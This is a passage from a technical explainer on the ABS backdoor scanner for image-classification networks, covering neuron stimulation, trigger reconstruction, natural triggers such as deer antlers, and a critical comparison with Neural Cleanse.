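$$f_\gamma(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\alpha\gamma}\,x + w_{\beta\gamma}v_\beta + b_\gamma), \qquad f_\theta(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\alpha\theta}\,x + w_{\beta\theta}v_\beta + b_\theta)$$

Everything here except $x$ is a constant, so each total is a straight line in $x$, and ReLU puts a bend where the line crosses zero. For γ, this turning point is at

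$$x_\gamma = -\frac{w_{\beta\gamma}v_\beta + b_\gamma}{w_{\alpha\gamma}}$$

and the formula for $x_\theta$ is the same with θ in place of γ. If the weights from α are positive, each function is zero below its turning point and rises in a straight line above it. The next layer combines the two:

$$f_\kappa(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_{\gamma\kappa}f_\gamma(x) + w_{\theta\kappa}f_\theta(x) + b_\kappa\big)$$

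Suppose $x_\gamma$ is smaller than $x_\theta$. There are then three ranges to consider:

- **Below $x_\gamma$:** γ and θ are both zero, so $f_\kappa$ is the constant $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_\kappa)$.
- **Between $x_\gamma$ and $x_\theta$:** Only γ is active. The total is $w_{\gamma\kappa}w_{\alpha\gamma}\,x + c$, with $c = w_{\gamma\kappa}(w_{\beta\gamma}v_\beta + b_\gamma) + b_\kappa$. If this line crosses zero inside the range, it adds a turning point at $x = -c/(w_{\gamma\kappa}w_{\alpha\gamma})$.
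- **Above $x_\theta$:** Both are active. The total is again a straight line, with slope $w_{\gamma\kappa}w_{\alpha\gamma} + w_{\theta\kappa}w_{\alpha\theta}$, and it can cross zero once more.

A few invented weights are enough to reproduce the ridge. Let α feed γ and θ with a weight of 1, let $v_\beta$ be 0, and let the biases of γ and θ be −60 and −70. The turning points are then at 60 and 70. Let κ have a bias of 0 and receive γ with a weight of 1 and θ with a weight of −2. Between 60 and 70, κ equals $x - 60$. Above 70, its total is $(x - 60) - 2(x - 70) = 80 - x$, which reaches zero at a new turning point, 80. If the car logit is $0.1 + 0.11\kappa$, it peaks exactly where the paper's example does:

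| Activation of α | 20 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of κ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Car logit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

The turning points depend on the image through $v_\beta$. If β also fed γ and θ with a weight of 1, and another image gave β an activation of 5, the turning points would be at 55, 65 and 75. The peak would move from 70 to 65 but keep its height.

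The same happens in each later layer. Between turning points, a neuron's inputs are straight lines, so their weighted sum is also a straight line, which ReLU can bend once. The logits are weighted sums without a ReLU, so they add no turning points. The neuron stimulation function is therefore continuous and made of straight pieces, however deep the network is.

Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to convolutional layers by rewriting them as ordinary layers with most connections missing. ResNet shortcuts add the outputs of two layers, which also keeps the function in straight pieces. Liu and colleagues treat pooling layers, which summarise small patches of the previous layer, as convolutions with fixed weights. This is correct for average pooling but not for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch. Max pooling still produces straight pieces, but it needs a different rule.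 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives one that places a turning point wherever a different value in the patch becomes the largest.

### The cost of an exact answer

A layer of $N$ neurons can add $N$ turning points, which divide the line into $N + 1$ ranges. Each neuron in the next layer can add a turning point in every range, making about $N^2$ in total. After $k$ layers, the worst case is $O(N^k)$ turning points, so three layers of 100 neurons could produce about a million. Sotoudeh and Thakur reach the same bound for a network's output along a straight line between two inputs. This is essentially the same problem, because changing α alone moves the layer's output along a straight line.

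The number of straight pieces in a ReLU network's output can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a network with four ReLU neurons per layer whose output has $4^L$ straight pieces after $L$ layers. With ten layers, and so 40 neurons in total, the output would have more than a million pieces.

Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. When they trained small, fully connected networks on handwritten digits, the number of pieces along lines through the training images stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. They also found that adding a little noise to the weights of a network built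 to have exponentially many pieces destroyed most of the pieces.

Liu and colleagues likewise say that there are far fewer turning points in practice than in the worst case. Their exact algorithm still took hours to scan a complex network such as a ResNet, which they considered too slow for a practical scanner.

Much of that time is probably due to the number of functions, since ABS sweeps each neuron separately for every image. The ResNet-18 in Wu and Wang's pruning experiments had 4,810 neurons, counting each channel as one, so ten images would require 48,100 sweeps. Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method often takes seconds for one line through a network with over 60,000 units. Even at one second per sweep, the scan would take more than 13 hours.

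### Sampling the curve

ABS therefore approximates each function by sampling it. For each chosen value of α, it runs only the layers after α and records the logits. Because the function is continuous and is made of straight pieces, a few well-placed samples can describe it accurately.

ABS starts sampling at α's activation for the clean image and moves outwards in both directions. Activations have no fixed upper limit, but every logit follows a straight line beyond the last turning point. Once the slopes of all classes have stayed constant over several consecutive samples, ABS widens the gaps between samples exponentially to confirm that the slopes remain constant, and then stops. Activations cannot fall below zero, so ABS checks a fixed number of evenly spaced points in the downward direction.

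This stopping rule can fail when a long flat stretch comes before the peak. On the invented curve above, samples at 20, 30 and 40 all give a car logit of 0.1. If the steps then grow to 20 and 40, the next samples are at 60 and 100, which also give 0.1, and the sweep misses the peak. How often this happens depends on the initial spacing and how many samples ABS requires before it widens the gaps.

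Between its end points, ABS samples more densely where the curve bends. If three consecutive samples for any class do not lie on a straight line, at least one turning point must lie between them, so ABS takes more samples there. For example, samples at 50, 65 and 80 give car logits of 0.1, 0.65 and 0.1, so ABS would add points between 50 and 80 and close in on the peak at 70. In practice, it saves time by ignoring small differences in slope, which hardly matter.

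Three samples can also lie on a straight line by accident. For example, samples at 20, 50 and 80 all give a car logit of 0.1 and miss the peak. To make this less likely, ABS offsets the sampling points of different classes. Suppose it samples the airplane logit at 35, 65 and 95, and the backdoor suppresses "airplane" in the same range where it raises "car". With an airplane logit of $1 - 0.08\kappa$, the three values are 1, 0.6 and 1. These do not lie on a straight line, so ABS takes more samples between 35 and 95, and any that fall between 60 and 80 reveal the car peak.

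The offset helps because all the logits are weighted sums of the same neurons in the last hidden layer, so a bend in one class's function usually appears in the others at the same activation. But this seems an indirect way to use the information, because running the network with α at 65 also produces the car logit, 0.65, without extra computation. Comparing every class at every sampled point would have revealed the peak directly.

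A finite set of samples cannot rule out a peak between them. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method found a stretch of "strong left" advice in the middle of a "weak left" region in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Samples at a fixed spacing had missed it. ABS's adaptive spacing should do better. A very narrow peak would also be inconvenient for the attacker, because the trigger would have to bring the neuron into that narrow range on every image.

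### Changing a whole channel at once

In a convolutional layer, the exact analysis treats every position in a channel's map as a separate neuron. The published code instead sets every position in a channel to the same value at once, according to Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) in *AGNES*. They object that real inputs may never produce such a map, so the effect on the output may be unrealistically strong. A small trigger might raise only one or two of the 36 positions in a 6 × 6 map, while this stimulation raises them all.

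Their own tool, AGNES, groups positions that have similar activations on clean images and changes only one representative of each group. They compared it with ABS on four convolutional networks for German traffic signs, using five semi-transparent triggers. ABS found no working trigger in 6 of the 20 combinations of network and trigger, and AGNES found none in 2. This supports their objection only modestly, because AGNES also differs from ABS in which neurons it stimulates at all. With an opaque trigger, both tools found at least one working trigger in all four networks.

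### From curves to candidates

Once ABS has the curves, it gives each neuron a score in four steps:

1. For each class and each clean image, compute the elevation, which is the peak of the class's logit minus its original value for that image. Skip images that already belong to the class.
2. For each class, keep the smallest elevation over the remaining images.
3. Sort the classes by this number.
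4. Subtract the second-highest number from the highest.

Written as a formula, with $y_j$ as the correct class of image $j$ and $x_j$ as the activation the neuron originally had for it, this is

$$E_i = \min_{j\,:\,y_j \neq i}\Big[\max_x Z_i^{(j)}(x) - Z_i^{(j)}(x_j)\Big], \qquad \text{score} = E_{(1)} - E_{(2)}$$

where $E_{(1)}$ and $E_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest of the $E_i$. In the example with the ridge, the elevation of "car" is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

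The table shows the calculation for three invented neurons and two images. All three neurons raise "car" more than any other class.

| Neuron | Elevation of "car", image 1 | Elevation of "car", image 2 | Minimum for "car" | Minimum for the next class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Q | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| R | 14 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

P behaves like a compromised neuron, because it raises one class strongly on both images and hardly affects the others.

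Neuron R has the highest single elevation, but its elevation is high on only one image. Taking the minimum across images rules out neurons like R, which respond to an ordinary feature that supports a class only when the rest of the image fits.

Q raises "car" as reliably as P does, but raises another class almost as much. Subtracting the second-highest elevation rules out neurons that represent a feature shared by several classes. Liu and colleagues found such a neuron in a network trained on CIFAR-10. It raised class 0 (airplanes) as much as a compromised neuron did, but raised class 7 (horses) by a similar amount.

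The minimum becomes a stricter test as the number of classes grows. With one image per class, CIFAR-10 has nine images for testing each possible target, but a network with three classes has only two. With two classes there is only one image, so the minimum filters out nothing. In the notes published with the code, Yingqi Liu describes a set of ten images for CIFAR-10 and a larger set of 50, and mentions that using more images can make the results more stable.

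Liu and colleagues describe a candidate as a neuron that raises one class above the others when its activation falls into a specific range, but the algorithm is more lenient. It compares the heights of the peaks but not their positions, so a neuron could qualify by raising "car" at an activation of 10 on one image and 70 on another. This helps when other neurons shift the peak, as β did above. The algorithm also compares a class's logit only with that logit's original value, so the logit can rise a long way without changing the predicted label.

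Some functions have no peak. In the first version of the toy layer, B feeds the target's logit with a weight of 3, so each extra unit of activation raises the logit by 3, without limit. ABS must then use the highest sampled value as the peak, and that value depends on where the sweep stopped. Some of the difference between two neurons' scores may therefore come from the sampling range.

Harmless neurons can also pass both filters. If a neuron represents a strong feature that only one class has, it can raise that class's output on every image and leave the other outputs unchanged, as a compromised neuron does. Other harmless neurons score highly only at activations that no real image can produce. Dhonthi and colleagues say that the resulting list contains many false positives. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring neurons in each network and tried to reconstruct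 a trigger from each.

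## How does ABS decide whether a suspicious neuron hides a backdoor?

The search leaves ABS with ten candidate neurons, some of which may raise a class's score only at activations that no real image produces. An attacker who uses a backdoor can change only the input, so ABS tries to construct a pattern that drives each candidate to a high activation when added to an image. It then tests whether the pattern changes how the network classifies other images.

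### Neurons that move together

When ABS stimulates a neuron, it holds the rest of the layer fixed. A real image can rarely change one neuron alone, because one part of an image usually affects many neurons at once, which Liu and colleagues call confounding.

Suppose a harmless neuron H responds to curved edges, and each unit of its activation adds 0.8 to the "car" logit. A neighbouring neuron G responds to the same edges with the same strength, but each unit of its activation subtracts 0.7 from that logit. If ABS sets H to 10 and leaves G at 0, the car logit rises by 8. But any pattern that brings H to 10 also brings G to 10, so it raises the logit by only 8 − 7 = 1.

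A compromised neuron's activation should be easier to change independently, because the trigger has to work on any image, whatever the activations of the other neurons. Liu and colleagues give an example from a backdoored network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A harmless neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions, so both were candidates. Across all the images, including triggered ones, the harmless neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, too low to raise the class's output, but a triggered image raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

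This shows that a harmless neuron's peak can lie far outside the range that real inputs produce. Some image might still reach the peak, and the measurement doesn't show which other neurons would change if one did. A defender also couldn't repeat the measurement, because it requires triggered images. On clean images alone, the compromised neuron's activation might be as low as the harmless one's.

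### Building a trigger from one neuron

ABS describes a possible trigger with two arrays of the same size as the image. The trigger $t$ holds new pixel values, and the mask $m$ controls where they replace the old ones. The stamped image is

$$x' = x \circ (1 - m) + t \circ m$$

where $\circ$ multiplies element by element. If a pixel is 0.2 in the image and 0.9 in the trigger, a mask value of 0 leaves it at 0.2 and a mask value of 1 changes it to 0.9. Liu and colleagues describe the mask as containing only zeros and ones, but their algorithm adjusts it in small steps, so it must also take values in between. A mask value of 0.5 would give 0.55.

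The algorithm looks for the $t$ and $m$ that minimise

$$\text{cost} = w_1 f_2 - w_2 f_1 + w_3 \sum m - w_4\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')$$

- $f_1$ is the candidate's activation on the stamped image. It has a minus sign, so a higher activation lowers the cost.
- $f_2$ measures how much the other neurons in the layer have changed. Keeping it low reproduces the conditions of the stimulation analysis.
- $\sum m$ is the size of the mask, so this term favours small triggers.
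- SSIM, the structural similarity index, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two images look more alike. This term matters mainly for photo filters and similar triggers.

The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set the relative importance of the terms. If the mask exceeds a maximum size, the algorithm adds another large penalty proportional to $\sum m$. In most experiments, the maximum was 6% of the image, or about 61 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

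ABS minimises the loss by gradient descent, changing the trigger and the mask at each step while keeping the network's weights fixed. The trigger usually starts as a copy of the image and the mask as random numbers.

In the published pseudocode, $f_2$ is the other neurons' new activations minus their old ones. As written, this would lower the loss whenever the other neurons became less active, and a rise in one neuron's activation could cancel a fall in another's. The stated aim is to minimise the changes, so the pseudocode probably leaves out an absolute value.

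The cost function also does not include the activation at which the stimulation curve peaked. In the earlier ridge example, the car logit peaks when α is 70 and returns to its original value by 80, so gradient descent could push α past the peak and produce a pattern that has no effect. This problem does not arise for neurons whose effect keeps growing with their activation.

### Why the search aims at a neuron

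The loss function has no term for the target label. ABS tries only to activate the neuron. If the predicted label then changes on new images, this is some evidence that the neuron controls the label.

Searching directly for a pattern that produces a given label can turn up an ordinary feature of that class instead of the trigger. Liu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues' trigger-reconstruction method, on a network that classified any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Depending on the random starting point, the method had a 60% chance of producing a pattern close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing one that resembled a wing.

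According to Yingqi Liu's notes published with the code, the later version of ABS for the TrojAI competition also includes a term that raises the target label's logit. This probably strengthens the reconstructed triggers, but it may bring back some of the risk of finding wings.

The reconstructions somewhat support the idea of confounding. In backdoored VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best patterns for harmless candidates increased the neuron's activation by up to 5.8 times its original value, but the highest logit rose only from −0.45 to 0.93. For compromised neurons, activation increased by 10.7 times and the logit rose from −0.43 to 9.17.

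Part of the difference in logits follows from how Liu and colleagues sorted the neurons. They counted a candidate as compromised if its trigger changed labels almost as well as the best one, and a trigger can't change a label without changing the logits. Still, the patterns made the harmless neurons much more active. Confounding can therefore stop a harmless neuron's activation from having much effect on the output, even though it doesn't always prevent a pattern from activating the neuron.

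ABS often finds several compromised neurons in one network. On average, 2 to 8 of the ten candidates were compromised, depending on the architecture and dataset, and a trigger reconstructed from any one of these compromised neurons could work.

### Triggers without a fixed pattern

No single patch can reproduce a photo filter, because the filter's effect on each pixel depends on the image. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as examples. Nashville makes a photograph yellowish and increases its contrast, while Gotham turns it black and white with a bluish tint.

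For such feature-space triggers, ABS replaces the stamping formula with a learned transformation. It takes the image together with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around each position, and multiplies them by a set of weights. For a single colour channel, the new value of pixel $p$ can be written as

$$x'_p = t_1 x_p + t_2 \max\nolimits_p + t_3 \min\nolimits_p + t_4\,\mathrm{avg}_p$$

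The trigger is now the list of weights $t$. With weights of 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 in a neighbourhood with an average of 0.5 become 0.65 and 0.35. This increases the contrast, and the same four weights will change another image differently.

The transformation covers the whole image and does not use the mask, but the rest of the procedure stays the same. Without a mask, the SSIM term limits the change. Otherwise, the search could activate the neuron by making the photograph unrecognisable.

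The balance between these terms matters more for filters than for patches. Liu and colleagues tested different weights for the terms on backdoored networks of one architecture. Changing $w_2$ or $w_3$ by a factor of 10,000 made no difference, and the reconstructed triggers still worked on 98% of images on average. Raising $w_4$ from its default of 10 to 100 cut this to 25%, presumably because the transformation could no longer change the image enough. The test included no clean networks, so it doesn't show how these weights affect false alarms.

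One layer of transformation is enough for simple filters, but Liu and colleagues leave more complex transformations to future work.

### From a trigger to a verdict

ABS builds a trigger for each candidate neuron from 30% of the available clean images. It then applies the trigger to the remaining images and measures the share that the network assigns to the target label. Liu and colleagues call this share REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger.

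To make the final decision, ABS compares a candidate's REASR with the scores of 100 neurons chosen at random from the same network. It classifies the network as backdoored if the candidate's score is an outlier. The comparison accounts for the fact that some networks may be easy to fool through almost any neuron.

Liu and colleagues do not say how far a score has to stand out. They report the raw REASR values because the final classification depends on settings like this threshold. The published code prints the highest REASR and, according to Liu's notes, saves images of triggers that score above 80%. A defender could use 80% as a rough cut-off, but the paper describes an outlier test instead.

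REASR is measured on very few images. With one image per class, CIFAR-10 provides ten, and ABS uses three to build the trigger and seven to test it. A pattern that works on half of all images has a 6% chance of working on at least six of those seven. With ten such patterns, the chance that at least one scores this high is about 48% if the results are independent, so a high score is much less surprising when it is the best of ten.

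The main published CIFAR-10 scores are all multiples of 10%, but a test on seven images can only give multiples of one seventh, such as 71% or 86%. This suggests that the scores cover all ten images, including the three used to build the trigger and the one that already belonged to the target class.

A defender with more images can get a more reliable score. When Liu and colleagues scanned 30 networks from a public collection, they still used one image per class for the scan but tested the resulting triggers on 1,000 other images.

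### Deer antlers

Some patterns change most labels even in a clean network, so more images would not solve every problem. In a few clean CIFAR-10 networks, ABS reconstructed antler-like triggers that made the networks classify other images as deer, with a REASR of 80%. Liu and colleagues explain that most deer in the dataset have antlers, so some networks learn to associate the two very strongly.

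A neuron that detects antlers can become a candidate because it represents a strong feature of one class, and it can then pass every later stage of ABS. A small antler-shaped patch can activate it without disturbing many other neurons, so the reconstruction succeeds. Its REASR may also be far above that of a random neuron, in which case the outlier test doesn't rule it out either.

Such features are common. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with the same first author as the ABS paper, examined 552 clean networks from the second round of TrojAI and found that up to 40% had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one network, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a pattern resembling that symbol and reported a backdoor. The pattern was an easier target than the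 antlers because it only had to turn one class into another.

Ordinary networks can also be fooled by patterns that work on almost any image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made an ordinary ImageNet network assign 93.82% of 50,000 validation images to one class. The paper reports 315 such natural backdoors in 56 networks downloaded from the internet.

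The size limit excludes some natural features, but a limit high enough to include every planted trigger can cause many false alarms. Liu, Shen and colleagues point out that covering 80% of an image with a picture of another class will usually change the label, whether or not the network has a backdoor. The planted polygons in the same TrojAI round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. With the limit set at 3,200 to include them all, ABS could raise false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

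### Is a natural trigger a backdoor?

The answer depends on whether a backdoor is defined by its effect or its origin. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger in relation to a network, a target label and a measure of distance between inputs, and uses attack success rate to estimate how reliably the trigger works. Antlers could qualify as a trigger under such a definition.

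Tao and colleagues deliberately include natural backdoors in their definition. Under it, the network must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must cause a wrong answer, the same transformation must work on most of the inputs it targets, and a person must still recognise the original class. The last condition excludes a picture that covers 80% of the image, but allows a small antler patch on a frog. They argue that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either.

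Liu, Shen and colleagues think the origin matters because users should reject a network with a planted backdoor but can keep one with a natural weakness if they take precautions. They also think it unfair to blame a network's creator for similarities between classes. The two papers share several authors, and their positions are compatible if one concerns the risk from manipulated inputs and the other concerns whether to trust the supplier.

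Even with access to the training data, it is difficult to tell whether an attacker planted a feature or the network learned it from ordinary images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to another image then pushed the network towards "cat". With the original dataset, adding a tennis ball similarly pushed the network towards "tennis ball". They conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. ABS has even less information, because it uses only the finished network and a few clean images.

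The TrojAI organisers had the same difficulty when they built networks for testing detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that a network that consistently misclassifies one kind of input may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. A patch that changes the label may also be an adversarial example, meaning an input altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. The organisers tried to reduce this confusion by making their test networks accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem. A defender scanning a downloaded network can't take the same measures, because someone else trained it.

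If the test used enough images, a high REASR is therefore good evidence that a small change can control the network's output, but weaker evidence that somebody planted this weakness. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the reconstructed trigger also appears in clean images of the target class, as antlers do in photographs of deer. With only one image per class, this check could miss a natural feature, because the one deer photographed might not have antlers.

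## How well did ABS detect backdoors in its first tests?

Liu and colleagues at Purdue tested ABS in 2019 on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They said most earlier work on backdoor defences had used fewer than ten networks. They planted the backdoors in 170 networks themselves and took the other seven backdoored networks from earlier papers, including three traffic-sign networks by Gu and colleagues that used the sticky-note, bomb and flower triggers.

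Their own backdoors used nine triggers. Five were patches: a yellow square, a red square, an irregular shape in each of those colours, and a patch in several pieces. Two were faint patterns added to the whole image, and two were the Nashville and Gotham photo filters. Most of the patches covered about 6% of the image.

On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, Liu and colleagues trained three networks for each of the seven patches and filters, one each with 1%, 9% and 50% of the training data poisoned. They used only the 50% level for the two faint patterns, which did not produce reliable backdoors at lower levels. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained these 23 backdoored networks and 20 clean ones. Each clean network started from different random weights and used a random 90% of the training data. ImageNet networks take much longer to train, so for ImageNet they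 trained one backdoored network per trigger and downloaded a single clean one.

The backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and most reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The largest drop was 10.3 percentage points, in a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with one of the faint patterns. A careful user might have rejected that network for its low accuracy, without using a scanner.

### The scores

ABS received one clean image per class and tried to reconstruct a trigger from each network's ten most suspicious neurons. The table gives the REASR, the share of clean images that the network classified under one label when the best reconstructed trigger was applied. NiN (Network in Network) is a small convolutional architecture, and the number after "ResNet" is the number of layers.

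| Dataset | Architecture | Highest score, clean networks (%) | Scores, backdoored networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 80 | 90–100 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 80 | 90–100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 60 | 90–100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 60 | 90–100 |
| German traffic signs | NiN | 33 | 97–100 |
| German traffic signs | VGG | 65 | 95–100 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet110 | 53 | 93–100 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 20 (one network) | 90–100 |
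| Faces | VGG | 10 (one network) | 100 |
| Age from a photograph | Five-layer network | 38 (one network) | 100 |
| American traffic signs | Fast R-CNN | 5 (one network) | 77–98 |

A small traffic-sign network from Wang and colleagues, which had no clean counterpart, also scored 100%.

The network with the bomb trigger had the lowest score, 77%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its task, which involves locating signs in a larger scene as well as classifying them. They still count the result as a success because the clean network for the same task scored only 5%.

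The reconstructed triggers looked much like the planted ones, though some appeared in a different part of the image. Those networks had learned to respond to the trigger wherever it was, so the starting point of the search determined where the reconstructed trigger appeared. Liu and colleagues also tried reconstructing triggers from all of a network's compromised neurons at once, in 15 NiN networks with patch triggers. The results looked no better than those from one neuron, which supports searching one neuron at a time.

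On CIFAR-10, the highest score for a clean NiN or VGG network was 80% and the lowest for a backdoored one was 90%, a difference of just one image if ABS measured the scores on ten images. However, only 2 of the 20 clean VGG networks reached 80%, because of natural features such as deer antlers, and most scored below 65%.

No single cut-off separates all the clean networks from all the backdoored ones, because the bomb network scored lower than the clean networks with antlers. The outlier test is meant to solve this, but Liu and colleagues did not publish its results. They claim a detection rate above 90% in most cases, but they do not report two numbers a user would want: the share of backdoored networks flagged and the share of clean networks flagged by mistake, both at a threshold fixed in advance.

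### How Neural Cleanse works

Liu and colleagues compared ABS with Neural Cleanse, the leading detector at the time. Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse around the idea that a backdoored model can be made to assign every image the target label by changing only as many pixels as the trigger covers, whereas any ordinary class should require changing many more.

For each class $c$, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that turns clean images into that class. With $t$ as the trigger and $m$ as its mask, as in ABS, it solves

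$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(c,\, f(x \circ (1-m) + t \circ m)\big) + \lambda \sum m$$

The first term is the classification error when $c$ counts as the right answer, and the second is the size of the mask. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. It then compares mask sizes, whereas ABS limits the size and compares success rates.

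This produces one patch size $s_c$ per class. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any of them is unusually small, using

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median of the absolute differences between the sizes and their median. A class with a small patch and an index above 2 counts as a target label. Suppose five classes need patches of 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the differences are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The first class has an index of 70/14.8, or about 4.7, so Neural Cleanse flags it.

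In their own tests, Wang and colleagues examined six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had an index above 3 and every clean one an index below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target label. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the correct label and 23 others.

### ABS against Neural Cleanse

The table shows Liu and colleagues' comparison, in per cent. They ran Neural Cleanse five times on each network and averaged the results, because its outcome depends on the random starting point. "Patches" includes the two faint patterns.

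| Dataset and architecture | ABS, patches | ABS, filters | Neural Cleanse, one image per class, patches | Same, filters | Neural Cleanse, full training data, patches | Same, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98 | 98 | 22 | 17 | 67 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98 | 97 | 27 | 17 | 60 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 100 | 98 | 7 | 17 | 73 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100 | 98 | 7 | 17 | 73 | 17 |
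| Traffic signs, NiN | 100 | 99 | 22 | 17 | 78 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 99 | 100 | 22 | 17 | 60 | 33 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 98 | 100 | 33 | 17 | 67 | 33 |

Liu and colleagues call all of these figures detection rates, but they measure different things. For Neural Cleanse, the figure is the share of backdoored networks in which it flagged the right label. For ABS, it is an average of REASR scores, which are shares of images. Two networks with scores of 100% and 60% would average 80%, whether ABS flagged one of them or both. This measure would also give ABS a "detection rate" of 80% on a clean network with antlers, where the correct rate is zero.

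Some of the ABS figures do not match the scores they supposedly average. The three American traffic-sign networks scored 97%, 77% and 98%, which average 91%, but the comparison lists 100%. For ImageNet patches, it lists 95%, although all seven scores are 100%.

A like-for-like comparison would probably still favour ABS. On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, every reported score for backdoored networks was at least 90% and no clean network scored above 80%, so a cut-off of 85% would have separated them almost perfectly. Neural Cleanse found only 60% to 78% of the patch backdoors on those datasets, even with the full training data. But the 85% cut-off is chosen after seeing the scores, while Neural Cleanse used a threshold its designers had already set.

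With one image per class, Neural Cleanse did badly because a small patch can easily turn ten images into almost any class. The patches for innocent labels therefore become small too, and the target label no longer stands out. Liu and colleagues tried different settings. In the best case for patches on VGG, the detection rate rose from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean networks classified correctly fell from 100% to 72%. Creating extra images by altering the existing ones raised detection on NiN to 60%, but only 40% of clean networks were then classified correctly. Neural Cleanse could not detect filter triggers with any amount of data, because it searches for a fixed patch.

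### Was the test fair to Neural Cleanse?

Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage in the main comparison because most of the patches covered about 6% of the image. In a separate test on a CIFAR-10 VGG network, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones.

Wang and colleagues had found much higher limits for Neural Cleanse. It detected white squares covering up to 19% of the image (14 × 14 pixels) on the German traffic signs, 18% on handwritten digits and 39% on the large face-recognition network. CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits both have ten classes, so the difference between them cannot be due to the number of classes, which Wang and colleagues expected to raise the limit. A more likely reason is that CIFAR-10 classes have compact natural features. If a small pair of antlers is enough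 to make the network classify most images as deer, the patch for that innocent label is small, and a moderate trigger no longer looks unusually small beside it.

In the comparison, Neural Cleanse ran out of time on networks with very many classes. After 96 hours of trying one label after another, it had not finished the face-recognition networks, which cover 2,622 people. But Wang and colleagues had already described a shortcut for such networks. It stops each search early, then completes it only for the most promising labels and a random sample of the others. On the network with 1,283 classes, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. With the shortcut, they had correctly flagged both face-recognition networks backdoored by neuron hijacking. The time-outs therefore show that the full search was impractical, but they are not evidence that Neural Cleanse would miss these backdoors.

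### Running times

Both methods used one image per class in the timing test. Liu and colleagues ran it on a server with eight graphics processors.

| Dataset and architecture | ABS, stimulation (seconds) | ABS, building triggers | ABS, total | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 35 | 80 | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| Traffic signs, NiN | 144 | 90 | 234 | 15,800 |
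| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 4,320 | 600 | 4,920 | Not finished |
| Faces, VGG | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 | Not finished |

The speed advantage of ABS over Neural Cleanse depends mostly on the number of classes. Neural Cleanse builds one trigger for every class, while ABS builds ten triggers for any network. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so both methods build ten triggers, and they took almost the same time on ResNet110. On traffic signs, which have 43 classes, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours.

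Stimulation takes up more of ABS's running time as the network gets larger, because ABS varies every neuron separately. On the face-recognition networks, stimulation took five hours, while building the ten triggers took five minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that a quick way of discarding uninteresting neurons would help.

Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm, a later scanner that repeatedly picks the most promising label and works on it for a while, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. Object detectors were harder to scan because a scanner has to consider many combinations of original object, target class and position. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per object detector, but existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average.

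### Thirty networks from the internet

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Fifteen classified people into eight age groups, and the other fifteen classified them into two genders.

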